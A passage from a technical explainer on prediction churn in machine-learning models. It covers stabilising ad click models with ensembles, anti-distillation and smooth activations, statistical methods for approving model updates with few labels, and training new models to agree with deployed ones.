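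|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir and Lin, an ad system in service | 17% | 12% | not reported | 7.5% |
| Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, Google search ads | 17% | 12% | 10% | under 10% |

Shamir and Lin also report that PD fell from 20% to 10% in a different system, though they don't say whether the 20% came from a single network or an ensemble.

The two rows probably describe the same system. The 17% and 12% figures match, both papers date from 2022 and concern click prediction for sponsored ads, and Shamir and Lin were members of the larger team. The two papers' SmeLU results are also compatible. Shamir and Lin got 7.5% with no loss of accuracy relative to the ensemble, and a 0.3% better ranking loss when they let PD rise to the ensemble's 12%. The larger team got under 10% with 0.1% better accuracy, which would fall between those two points if it also used the ensemble as its baseline. But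 neither paper states that the systems are the same, and Shamir and Lin mention several advertising products. It would be a mistake to count the two rows as independent confirmation, or to treat 17%, 12%, 10% and 7.5% as a series from one experiment.

Even a PD of 7.5% is larger than the differences that changed the winner of the yarn auction, so the winner of a close auction will still depend on which copy of the model is in service.

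### Why ensembles cost accuracy in ad models

Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces churn in ad models, as it does in image classifiers. In image classifiers it usually improves accuracy too, and researchers have found that several small networks can do better than one large network that uses the same amount of computation. Google's engineers found that for ads, the single large network does better.

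An ad model's inputs are mostly categories, such as the words in the query or the identity of the ad. The network stores a list of learned numbers, called an embedding, for each category, and looks up only the embeddings for the few categories present in an example. There are so many categories that embeddings make up most of the model's weights. By contrast, most of an image network's weights are in its internal layers, all of which process every image.

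Suppose an operator can use at most 96 numbers per category. A single network can use all 96, while each network in an ensemble of three gets 32. The hidden layers also shrink, though by less. Connecting two layers of 1,200 units takes 1.44 million multiplications, and three networks with the same total can each have layers of about 693 units.

Using smaller networks in an ensemble lowers an ad model's accuracy because ad models still improve when they grow, whereas many image networks have capacity to spare. Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, who consider any change above 0.1% significant, found that doubling the number of hidden layers raised accuracy by 0.13%. Ad models also see each training example only once, while image networks see each photograph many times. Snapp and Shamir (2021) explain in *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks* that averaging the narrower networks recovers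 some of the lost accuracy, but less than training all the weights together in one network would have gained.

Ensembles are also slow because each member needs its own lookup for every category and the embeddings are spread over many machines. In one system, replacing an ensemble with a single SmeLU network made training 33% faster and reduced ranking loss by over 0.5% at the same PD. Ranking loss is the share of pairs of clicked and unclicked ads for the same query that the model puts in the wrong order.

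### Pushing ensemble members apart

Anti-distillation tries to get more stability from an ensemble of a given size. In ordinary distillation, one model learns to match another's predictions. Shamir and Coviello did the reverse and added a penalty for members whose predictions resemble each other:

loss = the members' ordinary losses + λ × the sum over pairs of members of (the average of zᵢ × zⱼ over the batch)²

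Here zᵢ is member i's score for an example before conversion to a probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each member is also trained to predict clicks, so its outputs cannot be random.

The baseline for this method is the gain from an ordinary ensemble. If three members vary independently from one retraining run to the next, their average varies 1/√3, or 58%, as much as one member does. Shamir and Coviello tested three-member ensembles on hundreds of billions of ad examples and measured a PD of 11.25% for a single member and 6.5% for the ensemble, which is the 58% expected if members vary independently. To do better, either each member has to become more stable, or the members' variations have to offset each other, so that when one member's prediction is too high in a given run, another's tends to be too low.

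The results below compare PD with the cost in loss, as percentage changes from the ordinary ensemble. Positive changes are worse.

| Model | Log loss | Ranking loss | Relative PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member alone | +0.215% | +1.100% | 11.25% |
| Ordinary ensemble of three | 0 | 0 | 6.5% |
| Anti-distillation, λ = 0.5 | +0.379% | +0.073% | 4.73% |
| Anti-distillation, λ = 1 | +0.903% | +0.126% | 4.22% |
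| Anti-distillation, λ = 5 | +4.660% | +0.342% | 2.88% |
| Penalty on covariance, λ = 1 | +0.018% | +0.011% | 6.12% |
| Penalty on small differences, λ = 1 | +0.069% | +0.120% | 5.21% |

The ensemble is more accurate than the single member here because it is three times the size, so this doesn't contradict the finding that ensembles are less accurate than single models of the same size.

Anti-distillation at λ = 0.5 cut PD by more than a quarter, but log loss rose much more than ranking loss did, probably because the penalty multiplies the members' scores. A predicted click rate of 2% corresponds to a score of about −3.9, so if two members both predict 2%, the product of their scores is about 15. Moving both scores toward zero, a predicted click rate of 50%, reduces that product but harms calibration much more than the order of the ads. The covariance version subtracts each member's average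 score before multiplying, so shifting all the scores toward zero no longer reduces the penalty. This version barely increased loss, but it also barely reduced PD.

That would be a serious drawback for an auction that uses the predicted probabilities directly. Shamir and Lin still deployed anti-distillation models with no loss of accuracy, because other parts of those models, such as linear components, offset the penalty's harm to accuracy. Shamir and Coviello also found that changing the starting weights could improve stability with less harm to accuracy. Spreading the initial embeddings ten times as widely, with λ still at 0.5, lowered PD from 4.73% to 4.11% and left log loss almost unchanged.

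On the MNIST digits, anti-distillation did not visibly reduce accuracy. For ensembles of two, a weak penalty cut the average difference in probabilities between retrainings from 0.078 to 0.004, while accuracy stayed at 99.2%. The share of digits whose predicted label changed fell much less, from 0.64% to 0.38%. An ensemble of two trained this way had more stable probabilities than an ordinary ensemble of eight. MNIST is an easy task that leaves the networks with spare capacity, so these results are weak evidence of how the method would affect an ad model that has none.

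### Smoothing the activation function

Shamir and Lin got a larger reduction in churn by changing the network's activation function. Each unit in a hidden layer adds up its weighted inputs to get a number x, then applies the activation function to x. The usual choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.

Gradient descent uses this slope to decide how far to move the weights feeding the unit. *Reproducibility in Deep Learning and Smooth Activations* (Shamir and Lin, 2022), a post on Google's research blog, explains that when training pushes a unit's input below zero, the slope drops to 0, the unit stops responding, and other units have to compensate. Whether a unit crosses zero early in training can depend on the order of a few updates, so two copies can end up with different sets of inactive units, which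 lead to different low points in the loss surface.

SmeLU, short for smooth ReLU, replaces the corner with a curve of half-width β:

- output = 0 if x ≤ −β
- output = (x + β)² ÷ 4β if x is between −β and β
- output = x if x ≥ β

The slope inside the curve is (x + β) ÷ 2β, which rises steadily from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. Suppose rounding or a different update order leaves the same unit at +0.02 in one copy and −0.02 in another. With ReLU the slopes are 1 and 0, so the next update moves the unit in one copy and not in the other. With SmeLU and β = 1 the slopes are 0.51 and 0.49, so the unit moves by almost the same amount in both copies.

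SmeLU's output at x is also the average of ReLU's output from x − β to x + β, and this averaging smooths out ReLU's corner. Shamir and Lin plotted the loss of small random networks as they changed the inputs. With ReLU, the loss had many separate dips. With SmeLU, these dips merged or disappeared as β grew, which leaves fewer different places for two training runs to end up.

When β is much larger than x, the formula is close to the straight line β/4 + x/2. A network made only of such units is close to a linear model, which is very repeatable but less accurate. Choosing β therefore involves a tradeoff between PD and ranking loss. However, Shamir and Lin found that some smooth settings improve on ReLU in both, perhaps because the network is less likely to get stuck in a poor local minimum.

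One experiment compared activations without the complications of a production system by training a plain six-layer network on billions of ad examples. The network used only five input features, and all copies had the same initial weights. ReLU had a PD of 12%, which is unrelated to the 12% for the deployed ensemble. SmeLU had a PD of 7% and a better ranking loss than ReLU. Three other smooth functions could also beat ReLU on both measures. Swish had the best accuracy but a higher PD, while Softplus had a lower PD but poor accuracy. The differences among the smooth functions were small, so SmeLU's main advantage is that it needs only simple arithmetic, while Swish and Softplus need exponentials.

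An engineer has to choose β with repeatability in mind. Shamir and Lin also tried a generalized SmeLU whose shape the network learned along with its weights. Accuracy improved, but PD was poor, as one would expect when the training loss rewards only accuracy.

SmeLU also reduced changes that users could see. In a content recommendation system, it made recommendations swap places 6% less often. This figure can't be compared directly with the halving of PD in some ad systems, because Shamir and Lin don't report the recommendation system's PD.

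### Where smoothing stops helping

A smooth activation reduces the number of local minima in the loss surface, but more than one remains. Two training runs are more likely to end in the same minimum if they start close together and follow similar paths. Runs that start far apart may still end in different minima.

Snapp and Shamir tested this on synthetic data, where they knew the true probability of every label. They trained pairs of networks on 67 million examples each, in a single pass, and varied how far the examples could move from their original order. They shuffled the examples within windows that ranged from a single batch of 32 to about 34 million examples, half of the data.

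With identical initial weights and little shuffling, networks with well-chosen smooth activations had a lower PD than ReLU networks of similar loss. This advantage shrank and eventually vanished as shuffling increased. More shuffling raised PD but hardly changed loss. Different initial weights raised PD sharply even in networks with a single hidden unit and almost no shuffling.

Even a linear model, whose loss has a single minimum, had a high PD after heavy shuffling, because the two copies were still approaching that minimum from different directions when the data ran out. Further training reduced PD much more for the linear models than for the deep ones, which had settled in different minima. Starting both copies from an already trained network kept PD low despite heavy shuffling, but the comparison favours this method because those networks had in effect been trained on twice as much data.

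Smooth activations suit Google's search ads model well because it trains roughly in time order and engineers can give every copy the same initial weights. An image classifier usually reshuffles its training set every epoch, so smooth activations seem unlikely to reduce churn as much there. The benefit should also be smaller between the current model and a redesigned candidate, since networks with different layers can't share all their initial weights.

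### Disagreement that PD misses

Engineers measure PD on logged ads, but an auction also needs predictions for ads in positions where they rarely appear. Anil, Gadanho and colleagues describe two models that predict the same click rates for the logged ads for different reasons, so PD on those ads could be close to zero. Model A has learned that ads get clicks because they are at the top of the page, and model B that they get clicks because they are relevant. The models agree on relevant ads at the top, but model A predicts too few clicks for the same ads lower down, so the auction shows fewer of them.

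The engineers' remedy is to add constraints to the training loss. They select groups of unusual examples, such as strong ads that appeared at the bottom of the page, and penalize the model if its average prediction for a group differs from the group's actual click rate. This would rule out Model A's explanation. In a deployed test, the constraints reduced the difference in ads shown per query between two retrainings by 85%, while loss rose by 0.03%. The team calls this difference "churn", but it measures a change in the system's behaviour, not the share of labels that changed. The constraints did not reduce disagreement between the models' predictions in general, but they allowed the team to halve the number of ensemble members and keep the same system-level repeatability.

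### Evidence from outside Google

All the figures for anti-distillation and SmeLU come from Google employees, and the ad results use private data. Shamir and Lin chose their examples from systems where SmeLU had worked well enough to launch, so the reported gains are likely larger than an average system would get. They usually give one figure per system, without the spread between runs. However, Google replaced ensembles in several products based on these results, which it would have had little reason to do if accuracy had suffered.

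*Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related instability at Meta, where one model gives different predictions for two copies of the same ad. It traces the problem to shared embeddings. Meta has too many ads to give each its own embedding, so its system randomly assigns them to shared ones. Two identical ads with different ID numbers can therefore share embeddings with two unrelated sets of ads. Half of the ads in the system disappear within six days, so the meaning of each shared embedding also keeps changing.

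Zheng and colleagues instead grouped ads by their text, images and video, so that similar ads share an embedding. This reduced the average relative difference between predictions for two copies of an ad, calculated with the same formula as relative PD, by 43%. It also improved online performance by 0.15%. Unlike anti-distillation, the method made predictions more stable without reducing accuracy, because the model can use information from similar ads when an ad has few clicks.

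*LLM Retrieval for Stable and Predictable Ad Recommendations* (Sunkara, Karuppusamy and colleagues, 2026), from another Meta team, studies the step before ranking, where the system picks the candidate ads. The team published a slightly altered copy of each test ad and compared how many conversions, such as purchases, the original and the copy received. They counted only the part of the gap that chance would not easily explain. If each version had around 100 conversions, for example, a gap below about 16.5% would count as zero.

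They then added a language model that sorts ads by what they sell and proposes similar ones. The measured gap between copies fell by 8.62%, and the difference between the copies' total showings varied 45% less from day to day. The company's main measure of ad value rose by 0.45%. The trial did not change the ranking model, so it did not test whether two retrained ranking models would agree, with or without smooth activations.

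## Deciding whether a retrained model should replace the old one

A team that retrains a model then has two versions and must decide whether to launch the new one. Cormier and colleagues describe a procedure that practitioners often use instead of comparing accuracy on a fixed test set:

1. Run the incumbent and the candidate on a very large sample of unlabelled inputs, such as a billion examples.
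2. Collect the differences, meaning the inputs to which the two models give different labels.
3. Have people label a random sample of the differences.
4. Count the wins (the candidate is right and the incumbent wrong) and the losses (the reverse), and launch if the wins outnumber the losses by more than chance would explain.

The first two steps cost only computation. People label only inputs that can show which model is more accurate.

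### How many wins are enough

If the candidate is only as accurate as the incumbent and there are only two labels, each difference between their predictions is as likely to be a win for the candidate as a loss. Teams usually accept a candidate if the chance of it getting at least as many wins by luck is less than 5%. With ten differences, the candidate needs nine wins. Ten coin tosses have 1,024 equally likely sequences, of which one has ten heads and ten have nine, so the chance of at least nine wins by luck is 11 ÷ 1,024, or 1.1%. Another 45 sequences have eight heads, so the chance of at least eight wins is 5.5%, just over the limit.

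For larger samples, the candidate needs to win about half the sample plus 0.82 times the square root of the sample size. The last column below gives the true win-loss ratio at which a candidate would pass 95% of the time.

| Differences labelled | Wins needed | Losses allowed | Win-loss ratio needed in the sample | True ratio needed to pass 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 9.00 | 26.2 |
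| 100 | 59 | 41 | 1.44 | 1.97 |
| 1,000 | 527 | 473 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 5,083 | 4,917 | 1.03 | 1.07 |

The last two columns differ because samples vary. A candidate that wins 59% of all differences will win fewer than 59 in almost half of samples of 100.

### How churn raises the cost of labelling

Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. Churn could then be anywhere from 1% to 19%. At 1% churn, the new model is right every time the two models disagree, so labeling ten disagreements is more than enough to show that it is better. Even five in a row would happen by luck only 3.1% of the time. At 19% churn, the new model is right on ten disagreements for every nine that the old model gets right, and Cormier and colleagues estimate that the team must label almost 1,000 disagreements.

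Even a sample of 1,000 differences would confirm this real improvement only about half the time, because it would contain 526 wins on average and the team needs 527. To confirm it 95% of the time, the team would have to label about 3,900 differences.

With two labels, a candidate with churn c and accuracy gain g wins a share ½ + g/(2c) of the differences. When wins and losses are nearly balanced, this gives

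labels for an even chance of confirming the gain ≈ 2.7 × (c ÷ g)²

and a 95% chance takes about four times as many. Halving churn at the same gain therefore cuts the number of labels to a quarter.

A large gain in accuracy can be harder to confirm than a small one. Cormier and colleagues took nine pairs of old and new models and calculated the chance that 100 labelled examples on which the two models disagreed would show a significant improvement. One new model, which predicted the popularity of news articles, improved accuracy from 64.5% to 65.1% but had only an 8.5% chance, because its win-loss ratio (errors corrected to errors introduced) was 1.07. Another, which predicted activity on Twitter, improved accuracy by only 0.2 points but had an 83% chance, with a ratio of 1.71. Only two of the nine pairs had a better than even chance, which is one reason to train a new model to agree with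 the old one.

With more than two classes, two models can disagree on an example and both be wrong, so the difference is neither a win nor a loss. This was true of about two-fifths of the differences between the retrained ImageNet classifiers described earlier. If a team labeled 100 examples on which two of those classifiers disagreed, about 40 of the labels would not help show which one is more accurate.

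Labelling mistakes also increase the number of labels the team needs. If people mislabel 10% of the differences at random, the excess of wins over losses shrinks by a fifth, and the number of labels needed rises by about 56%. Mistakes are probably more common on these inputs than on ordinary ones, since models tend to disagree about hard cases.

### Why a fixed test set is not enough

A fixed test set may contain too few examples on which the old and new models disagree to show which is better. Cormier and colleagues give the example of a small change to one input feature that alters 0.1% of predictions. A test set of 10,000 examples would contain only ten disagreements, and the new model would have to win nine of them for the improvement to be statistically significant. A billion unlabelled examples would contain about a million disagreements.

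Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, present a tool that automatically tests every new version of a model, and calculate how many labels such tests need. With a standard statistical bound, measuring one model's accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% confidence requires over 46,000 labels. If the old and new models differ on at most 10% of inputs, the team can measure the difference in their accuracy just as precisely with 2,188 labels. It runs both models on about 22,000 inputs and labels only those on which they differ. At five seconds per label, labeling them takes about three hours.

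A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse, because developers who learn whether one version passed can adjust the next to suit that set. After 32 tests, there are 2³² possible sequences of passes and failures. To allow for all of them, the tool needs about 157,000 labels instead of 46,000 to measure one model's accuracy. The team can avoid most of the extra labels by hiding the results from the developers or by replacing the test set as soon as a version passes.

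Old test data can also give the wrong baseline. Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, updated a network that checks recordings from implanted heart monitors for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They ran both versions on 4,302 new recordings and labelled only the 307 on which the versions disagreed, which reduced labelling by 93%.

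The team mainly wanted to raise specificity, the share of recordings without the condition that the network correctly clears. Labels on the recordings where the two versions disagree show how many more the new version clears correctly. To convert that count into a specificity, the team assumed that the old version's specificity (72.7%) and the share of recordings with the condition (61.5%) were the same as in an earlier study. This gave an estimated specificity of 87.5% for the new version.

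They then labelled all of a second set of 1,372 recordings from other patients, where the new version's specificity was 88.9%. This was close to the first estimate, partly by luck, because that estimate had assumed too low a baseline and too large a gain, and the two errors largely cancelled. The old version's specificity on these patients was 81.4%, so the real gain was 7.5 points, whereas the first estimate implied a gain of nearly 15.

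Even a correct measurement of accuracy may not settle the decision, because accuracy is often not the operator's real goal. Bahri and Jiang describe a model that improves the predicted click-through rate although the operator wants revenue or satisfied users. Operators therefore still run live trials.

### Stopping as soon as the result is clear

The win counts in the table above are valid only if the team decides in advance how many differences to label. A team that checks after every label and stops at the first passing result will approve a candidate that is only as good as the old model far more than 5% of the time, and with unlimited labels it would eventually approve every such candidate.

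*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a betting rule that lets the team check the results at any time. The team starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets half of its current wealth that the next difference between the models will be a win for the candidate. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The team accepts the candidate if the wealth reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet multiplies the wealth by at most 1 on average, and Ville's theorem then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 to 1 in 20.

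Eight straight wins are enough. Nine wins and one loss, which would pass the ordinary test, leave the wealth at 19.2, just short of the threshold. A fixed bet of one half works poorly when churn is high, because the wealth tends to shrink unless wins outnumber losses by more than about 1.7 to 1. The rule would almost never confirm the one-point gain at 19% churn, however many labels the team collected. Betting about 5% of the wealth would confirm that gain after roughly 2,200 labels, but the team would have to know roughly how good the candidate was to choose the right bet.

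ZayxShawn tested the rule on small language models that repeatedly revised their own instructions. In this test, the usual method kept any revision that raised the score on a reused set of 40 questions. When no real improvement was available, this method accepted 13 to 21 revisions per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain on 120 fresh questions. The weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The betting rule accepted almost nothing. Its guarantee covers each candidate separately, so a team that tests 20 worthless candidates could still expect to accept up to one.

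### Certifying that an update does no harm

Many updates aim to keep accuracy the same, for example while making a model cheaper to run. The team then needs evidence that the candidate is not noticeably worse, and it can sometimes get this without any labels. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, starts from the identity

drop in accuracy = churn × (share of differences that are losses − share that are wins)

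A retrained model's accuracy can't drop by more than its churn against the old model, because wherever the two agree, both are right or both are wrong. A team that will tolerate a drop of one percentage point can therefore approve the new model without labels if it can show that churn is below 1%. For example, if the models agree on all 300 randomly chosen inputs, the ordinary 95% upper limit on churn is just under 1%. A team that monitors the result continuously needs somewhat more inputs.

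If churn is too high for this, Balachandran's protocol, DISCERN, has people label a random sample of the differences and weights the results to make up for those it skipped. If it labels half of them, each labelled difference counts double. It keeps a running range of plausible values for the drop and stops in one of two cases:

- **Safe:** the whole range is below the tolerance.
- **Regression:** the whole range is above zero, so the candidate is less accurate.

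With a probability the team chooses, such as 95%, DISCERN is guaranteed never to issue a false verdict, no matter when the team looks at the results or stops. A second model can choose which differences people label. If it chooses badly, the team wastes labels, but the guarantee still holds.

Balachandran also proved a lower limit on the number of labels that any such method must use on average:

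labels ≥ (churn ÷ tolerance)² ÷ 4 × ln(1 ÷ (2.4 × allowed error rate))

The proof compares two cases. Each model makes the same predictions in both, but the true labels differ. In the first case losses and wins are equally common, and in the second extra losses lower accuracy by exactly the tolerance. Only labels on examples where the models' predictions differ can distinguish the two cases. At 19% churn and a one-point tolerance, the team has to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 52.6% of the time, the same problem as in the example from Cormier and colleagues. The formula gives about 190 labels at a 5% error rate, and the proof supports a limit four times as high.

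### How often updates pass without labels

Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of models whose true difference in accuracy was known. With a one-point tolerance, 56% of the 1,672 audits of harmless updates needed no labels. For harmless updates with churn above 1%, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every input. DISCERN raised an alarm in 651 of the 660 audits where the candidate was at least two points worse, and raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities.

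The 56% figure depends heavily on the choice of updates. In 715 of the pairs, the team retrained or altered only the classifier head, the last part of the network. Retraining such a small part usually leads to almost the same solution each time. Median churn was between zero and about 0.3% for each type of harmless update. The fully retrained image classifiers that Bhojanapalli and colleagues studied had churn of 5.7% to 27%, so none of them could have passed a one-point test without labels.

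The other 70 pairs were language models of up to 1.4 billion weights that Balachandran fine-tuned on text classification. Their churn reached 31%. Some candidates that differed only in random seed or data sample were actually less accurate and set off the alarm. These pairs are closer to ordinary retraining, but there are few of them.

The experiments also don't confirm the squared relationship in the theory. The number of labels rose in direct proportion to churn, because at low churn a different term in the upper limit dominates. DISCERN's range excluded the true value in only 0.02% of the main audits, although the setting allowed 5%, so a less cautious method could probably reach the same verdicts with fewer labels.

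### When agreement does not mean equal performance

The identity is exact if the operator cares only about the predicted label. It fails if the operator uses the probability itself, as in the ad auctions described earlier. Suppose two models give the positive label probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95, and the label is positive. Both models are right, so there is no churn and no difference in accuracy, but their cross-entropy losses are 0.60 and 0.05.

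Balachandran offers a weaker version for such cases, which replaces churn with the average gap between the models' outputs:

difference in loss ≤ L × average gap

Here L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the output. For squared error on a probability, L is 2, so an average gap of 0.004 limits the difference in loss to 0.008. Cross-entropy has no finite L, because it rises ever more steeply as the probability of the true label approaches zero. Even if the operator keeps all probabilities between 1% and 99%, L is about 100, and the same gap limits the difference in loss only to about 0.4. That limit is useless for ads, because a good model of a 2% click rate has a loss of about 0.1.

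The identity also compares the models one input at a time, so it doesn't capture effects on the rest of the system, such as a change in which ads users see. Because it covers only the average, it can't show whether a candidate with the same overall accuracy is worse for one group of users. DISCERN can audit groups separately, but only if the team names them in advance.

For the guarantee to hold, the team must also choose which inputs to label without knowing the outcomes. If it labels inputs because users complained about them, its sample will contain too many losses or too many wins.

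### Using another model to reduce labelling

Two versions of a system that writes free text rarely give identical answers, so almost every input counts as a difference. The identity still holds but saves hardly any labels. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, studied question-answering systems for which at most 10% of the answers were identical.

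SOLD uses a language model as a judge. For each question, the judge estimates the probability that only the new version is right, that only the old one is, or neither. These probabilities give an initial estimate of the change in accuracy. People then label a random sample of questions, with some questions more likely to be drawn than others, and SOLD uses the labels to correct the estimate for the judge's errors.

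SOLD sets a minimum labelling rate for each question, in proportion to how far the result could fall below the judge's estimate. If the team rarely labelled questions on which the judge is confident, each one it did label would have to stand for many others. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version is right on one of these questions, and in fact only the old one is. That single mistake would change the estimate greatly. The betting rule would have to allow for such mistakes by making tiny bets, which would slow every decision.

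DISCERN needed 2.59 times as many labels as SOLD on average on the free-text questions, and 6.65 times as many on a set of multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was far stronger than the Llama and Mistral models it judged. An operator updating one of the strongest available models has no judge that much stronger than the model. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a judge no more accurate than the model under test can at most halve the number of labels needed.

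### Many updates in a row

An update judged "safe" can still be slightly worse than the model it replaces, and these small losses add up. If ten successive updates each lower accuracy by 0.3 points, all ten can correctly pass a test with a one-point tolerance, and the final model is three points worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. In their simulations, simple approval rules regularly led to bio-creep. Rules that limited errors over the whole series of approvals controlled it and still approved most of the useful updates.

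Balachandran's remedy is to divide the allowed error rate among all future updates, so that the chance of any false verdict stays below a fixed limit. This guards against mistaken approvals, but in the example above every approval was correct. To catch that decline, a team also has to compare each candidate with a fixed older model. This usually takes more labels, because churn tends to be higher between models that are several updates apart.

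Changes in the incoming data can also invalidate the guarantees. According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), methods that control errors over a series of approvals do so only if the data distribution stays the same. When Balachandran simulated sudden bursts of unusual inputs, DISCERN's range did not contain the true average difference in 15.9% of audits, instead of the intended 5%. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 inputs lowered the rate to 6.5%.

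## Training a new model to agree with the one in service

A candidate model that changes only the predictions it improves takes less work to check before launch and breaks less of the software around it. Engineers can train for this directly. *Churning Out Machine Learning Models* (Krisiloff, 2019) describes how FireEye, a security company, tried this on a malware detector. The detector was a boosted-tree model rather than a neural network. Such a model is a long series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones.

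### Alert rules and exception lists

A security product rarely uses a detector's score alone. In Krisiloff's example, a system raises an alert about a web address if the detector's estimated probability that it is malicious is above 0.9, or above 0.5 if the address is also on a blacklist that contains some errors. If a retrained model scores all .com addresses slightly higher, a harmless address that moves from 0.87 to 0.91 now triggers an alert, and so does a wrongly blacklisted one that moves from 0.48 to 0.52. Engineers may have to reset both thresholds even if the new model is more accurate.

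Security companies also keep exception lists of harmless files that the model wrongly flags and malicious files that it misses. These lists fit the mistakes of one model, so after retraining, the team has to run the new model on a large collection of files to find its new mistakes and update the lists.

### Three ways to retrain the detector

Krisiloff used EMBER, a public collection of 1.1 million Windows program files that first appeared in 2017. The baseline model had 1,000 trees and trained on the files from January to August. Krisiloff ran it on the September and October files, as if it were in service, and added the ones it misclassified to the training data. Three new models with 1,100 trees each then trained on the enlarged set:

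- Standard retraining built all the trees from scratch.
- Incremental training kept the baseline's 1,000 trees and added 100.
- Reweighted training built all the trees from scratch but gave less weight to files that the baseline had misclassified.

The table compares them on the files from November and December. Krisiloff's "bad churn" is the negative flip rate. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

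| Model | Accuracy | Bad churn | Mistakes corrected per new mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.10% | | |
| Standard retraining | 99.33% | 0.12% | about 3 |
| Incremental training | 99.34% | 0.05% | about 5 |
| Reweighted training | 99.38% | 0.09% | about 4 |

Standard retraining made 246 mistakes that the baseline had not made, and incremental training made 113. The incremental model also corrected 84% of the baseline's mistakes from September and October. Incremental training works only if the input features stay the same, because the old trees cannot use new ones.

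Reweighting also works with new features. It changed almost as many labels as standard retraining (0.46% against 0.47%, calculating churn as the accuracy gain plus twice the negative flips), but more of the changes were corrections.

Krisiloff had expected both low-churn methods to lose some accuracy and suggests that mislabelled files explain why they didn't. If a model misclassifies a file that it trained on, the file's label is more likely than most to be wrong, so giving that file less weight limits the harm from bad labels. The new data may also have mattered. Every file added from September and October was one that the baseline got wrong, so standard retraining gave full weight to a batch of unusual cases. The evidence for a gain in accuracy is weak, though, because Krisiloff gives only one figure per model, and the difference between 99.33% and 99.38% is about 100 files out of roughly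 200,000.

### Relabelling the training data

FireEye adapted its weights from a 2016 method by Cormier and colleagues, which enters every training example twice, once under each label, with different weights. Cormier and colleagues got better results from a simpler method that changes the labels. They wrote the two labels as +1 and −1 and used the incumbent's score f, whose sign gives its prediction:

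- new label = α × f + (1 − α) × true label, if the incumbent is right
- new label = ε × true label, if the incumbent is wrong

The candidate then learns to reproduce these numbers. Suppose the true label is +1 and both α and ε are 0.5. If the incumbent's score was +0.2, the new label is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. If its score was −0.4, the new label is 0.5, which still pushes the candidate toward the right answer, but less strongly than a label of 1 would. A larger α pulls the candidate closer to the incumbent's correct predictions. A smaller ε weakens the corrections, which reduces churn but also lowers accuracy somewhat.

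This only helps with the second version of a model. To make the first version easier to agree with, Cormier and colleagues prepared it with a Markov chain, a process in which each step depends only on the one before:

1. Draw a random 80% of the training examples and drop three to seven input features, to imitate the difference between one version and the next.
2. Train a model on this reduced set, with labels adjusted toward the previous model in the chain.
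3. Repeat 30 times, by which point the starting model no longer matters.
4. Train the version to launch on all the data, with labels adjusted toward the last model in the chain.

They tested both methods on three public data sets: Nomao (matching records that describe the same place), news article popularity, and Twitter activity. They trained the first version on 4,000 or 8,000 examples and the second on 5,000 or 10,000, with a few more features. The algorithms were ridge regression (a linear model), random forests (averages of many decision trees) and support vector machines (SVMs). The table shows churn as a percentage of the churn with ordinary retraining, and the accuracy of the second version.

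| Data and algorithm | Churn, relabelling | Churn, with chain | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, relabelling | Accuracy, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomao, ridge | 54% | 54% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Nomao, forest | 83% | 83% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Nomao, SVM | 75% | 69% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| News, ridge | 75% | 78% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.1% |
| News, forest | 69% | 67% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 64.8% |
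| News, SVM | 77% | 86% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Twitter, ridge | 85% | 65% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| Twitter, forest | 86% | 77% | 96.4% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Twitter, SVM | 70% | 70% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.2% |

Relabelling cut churn by 25% on average, and adding the chain, which took 30 extra training runs, raised that reduction to only 28%. Accuracy hardly changed, except that the random forest on news lost 0.4 points. Cormier and colleagues say the chain raised the first ridge model's accuracy on the Twitter data by 2.3%, but their table shows a gain of only 0.4 points. The ratio of wins to losses improved in six of the nine cases and worsened in three, so relabelling sometimes suppressed corrections along with needless changes.

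### A limit on churn amounts to distillation

*Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) works out what the best candidate looks like if its churn against the incumbent, measured by KL divergence, must stay under a fixed limit. The Google group behind the paper included Bahri and Jiang, who had developed neighbour smoothing.

For one input, let p be the true probabilities of the labels, g the incumbent's and h the candidate's. The candidate's expected cross-entropy loss is −(the sum over labels of p × ln h). Its divergence from the incumbent is −(the sum over labels of g × ln h), plus a term that does not depend on h. For any limit on the average divergence, there is a weight λ between 0 and 1 such that the best allowed candidate minimizes

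λ × loss + (1 − λ) × divergence

Adding the two sums gives −(the sum over labels of [λp + (1 − λ)g] × ln h) plus a constant. This is the cross-entropy against a blend of p and g, and it is lowest when h equals the blend:

best allowed candidate = λp + (1 − λ)g

With a churn limit of zero, λ is 0, so the candidate copies the incumbent. If the limit is loose enough, λ is 1 and the candidate can match the true probabilities.

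Suppose 80% of a certain kind of file are malicious but the incumbent puts the probability at 40%.

| λ | Candidate's prediction | Divergence from incumbent | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.835 |
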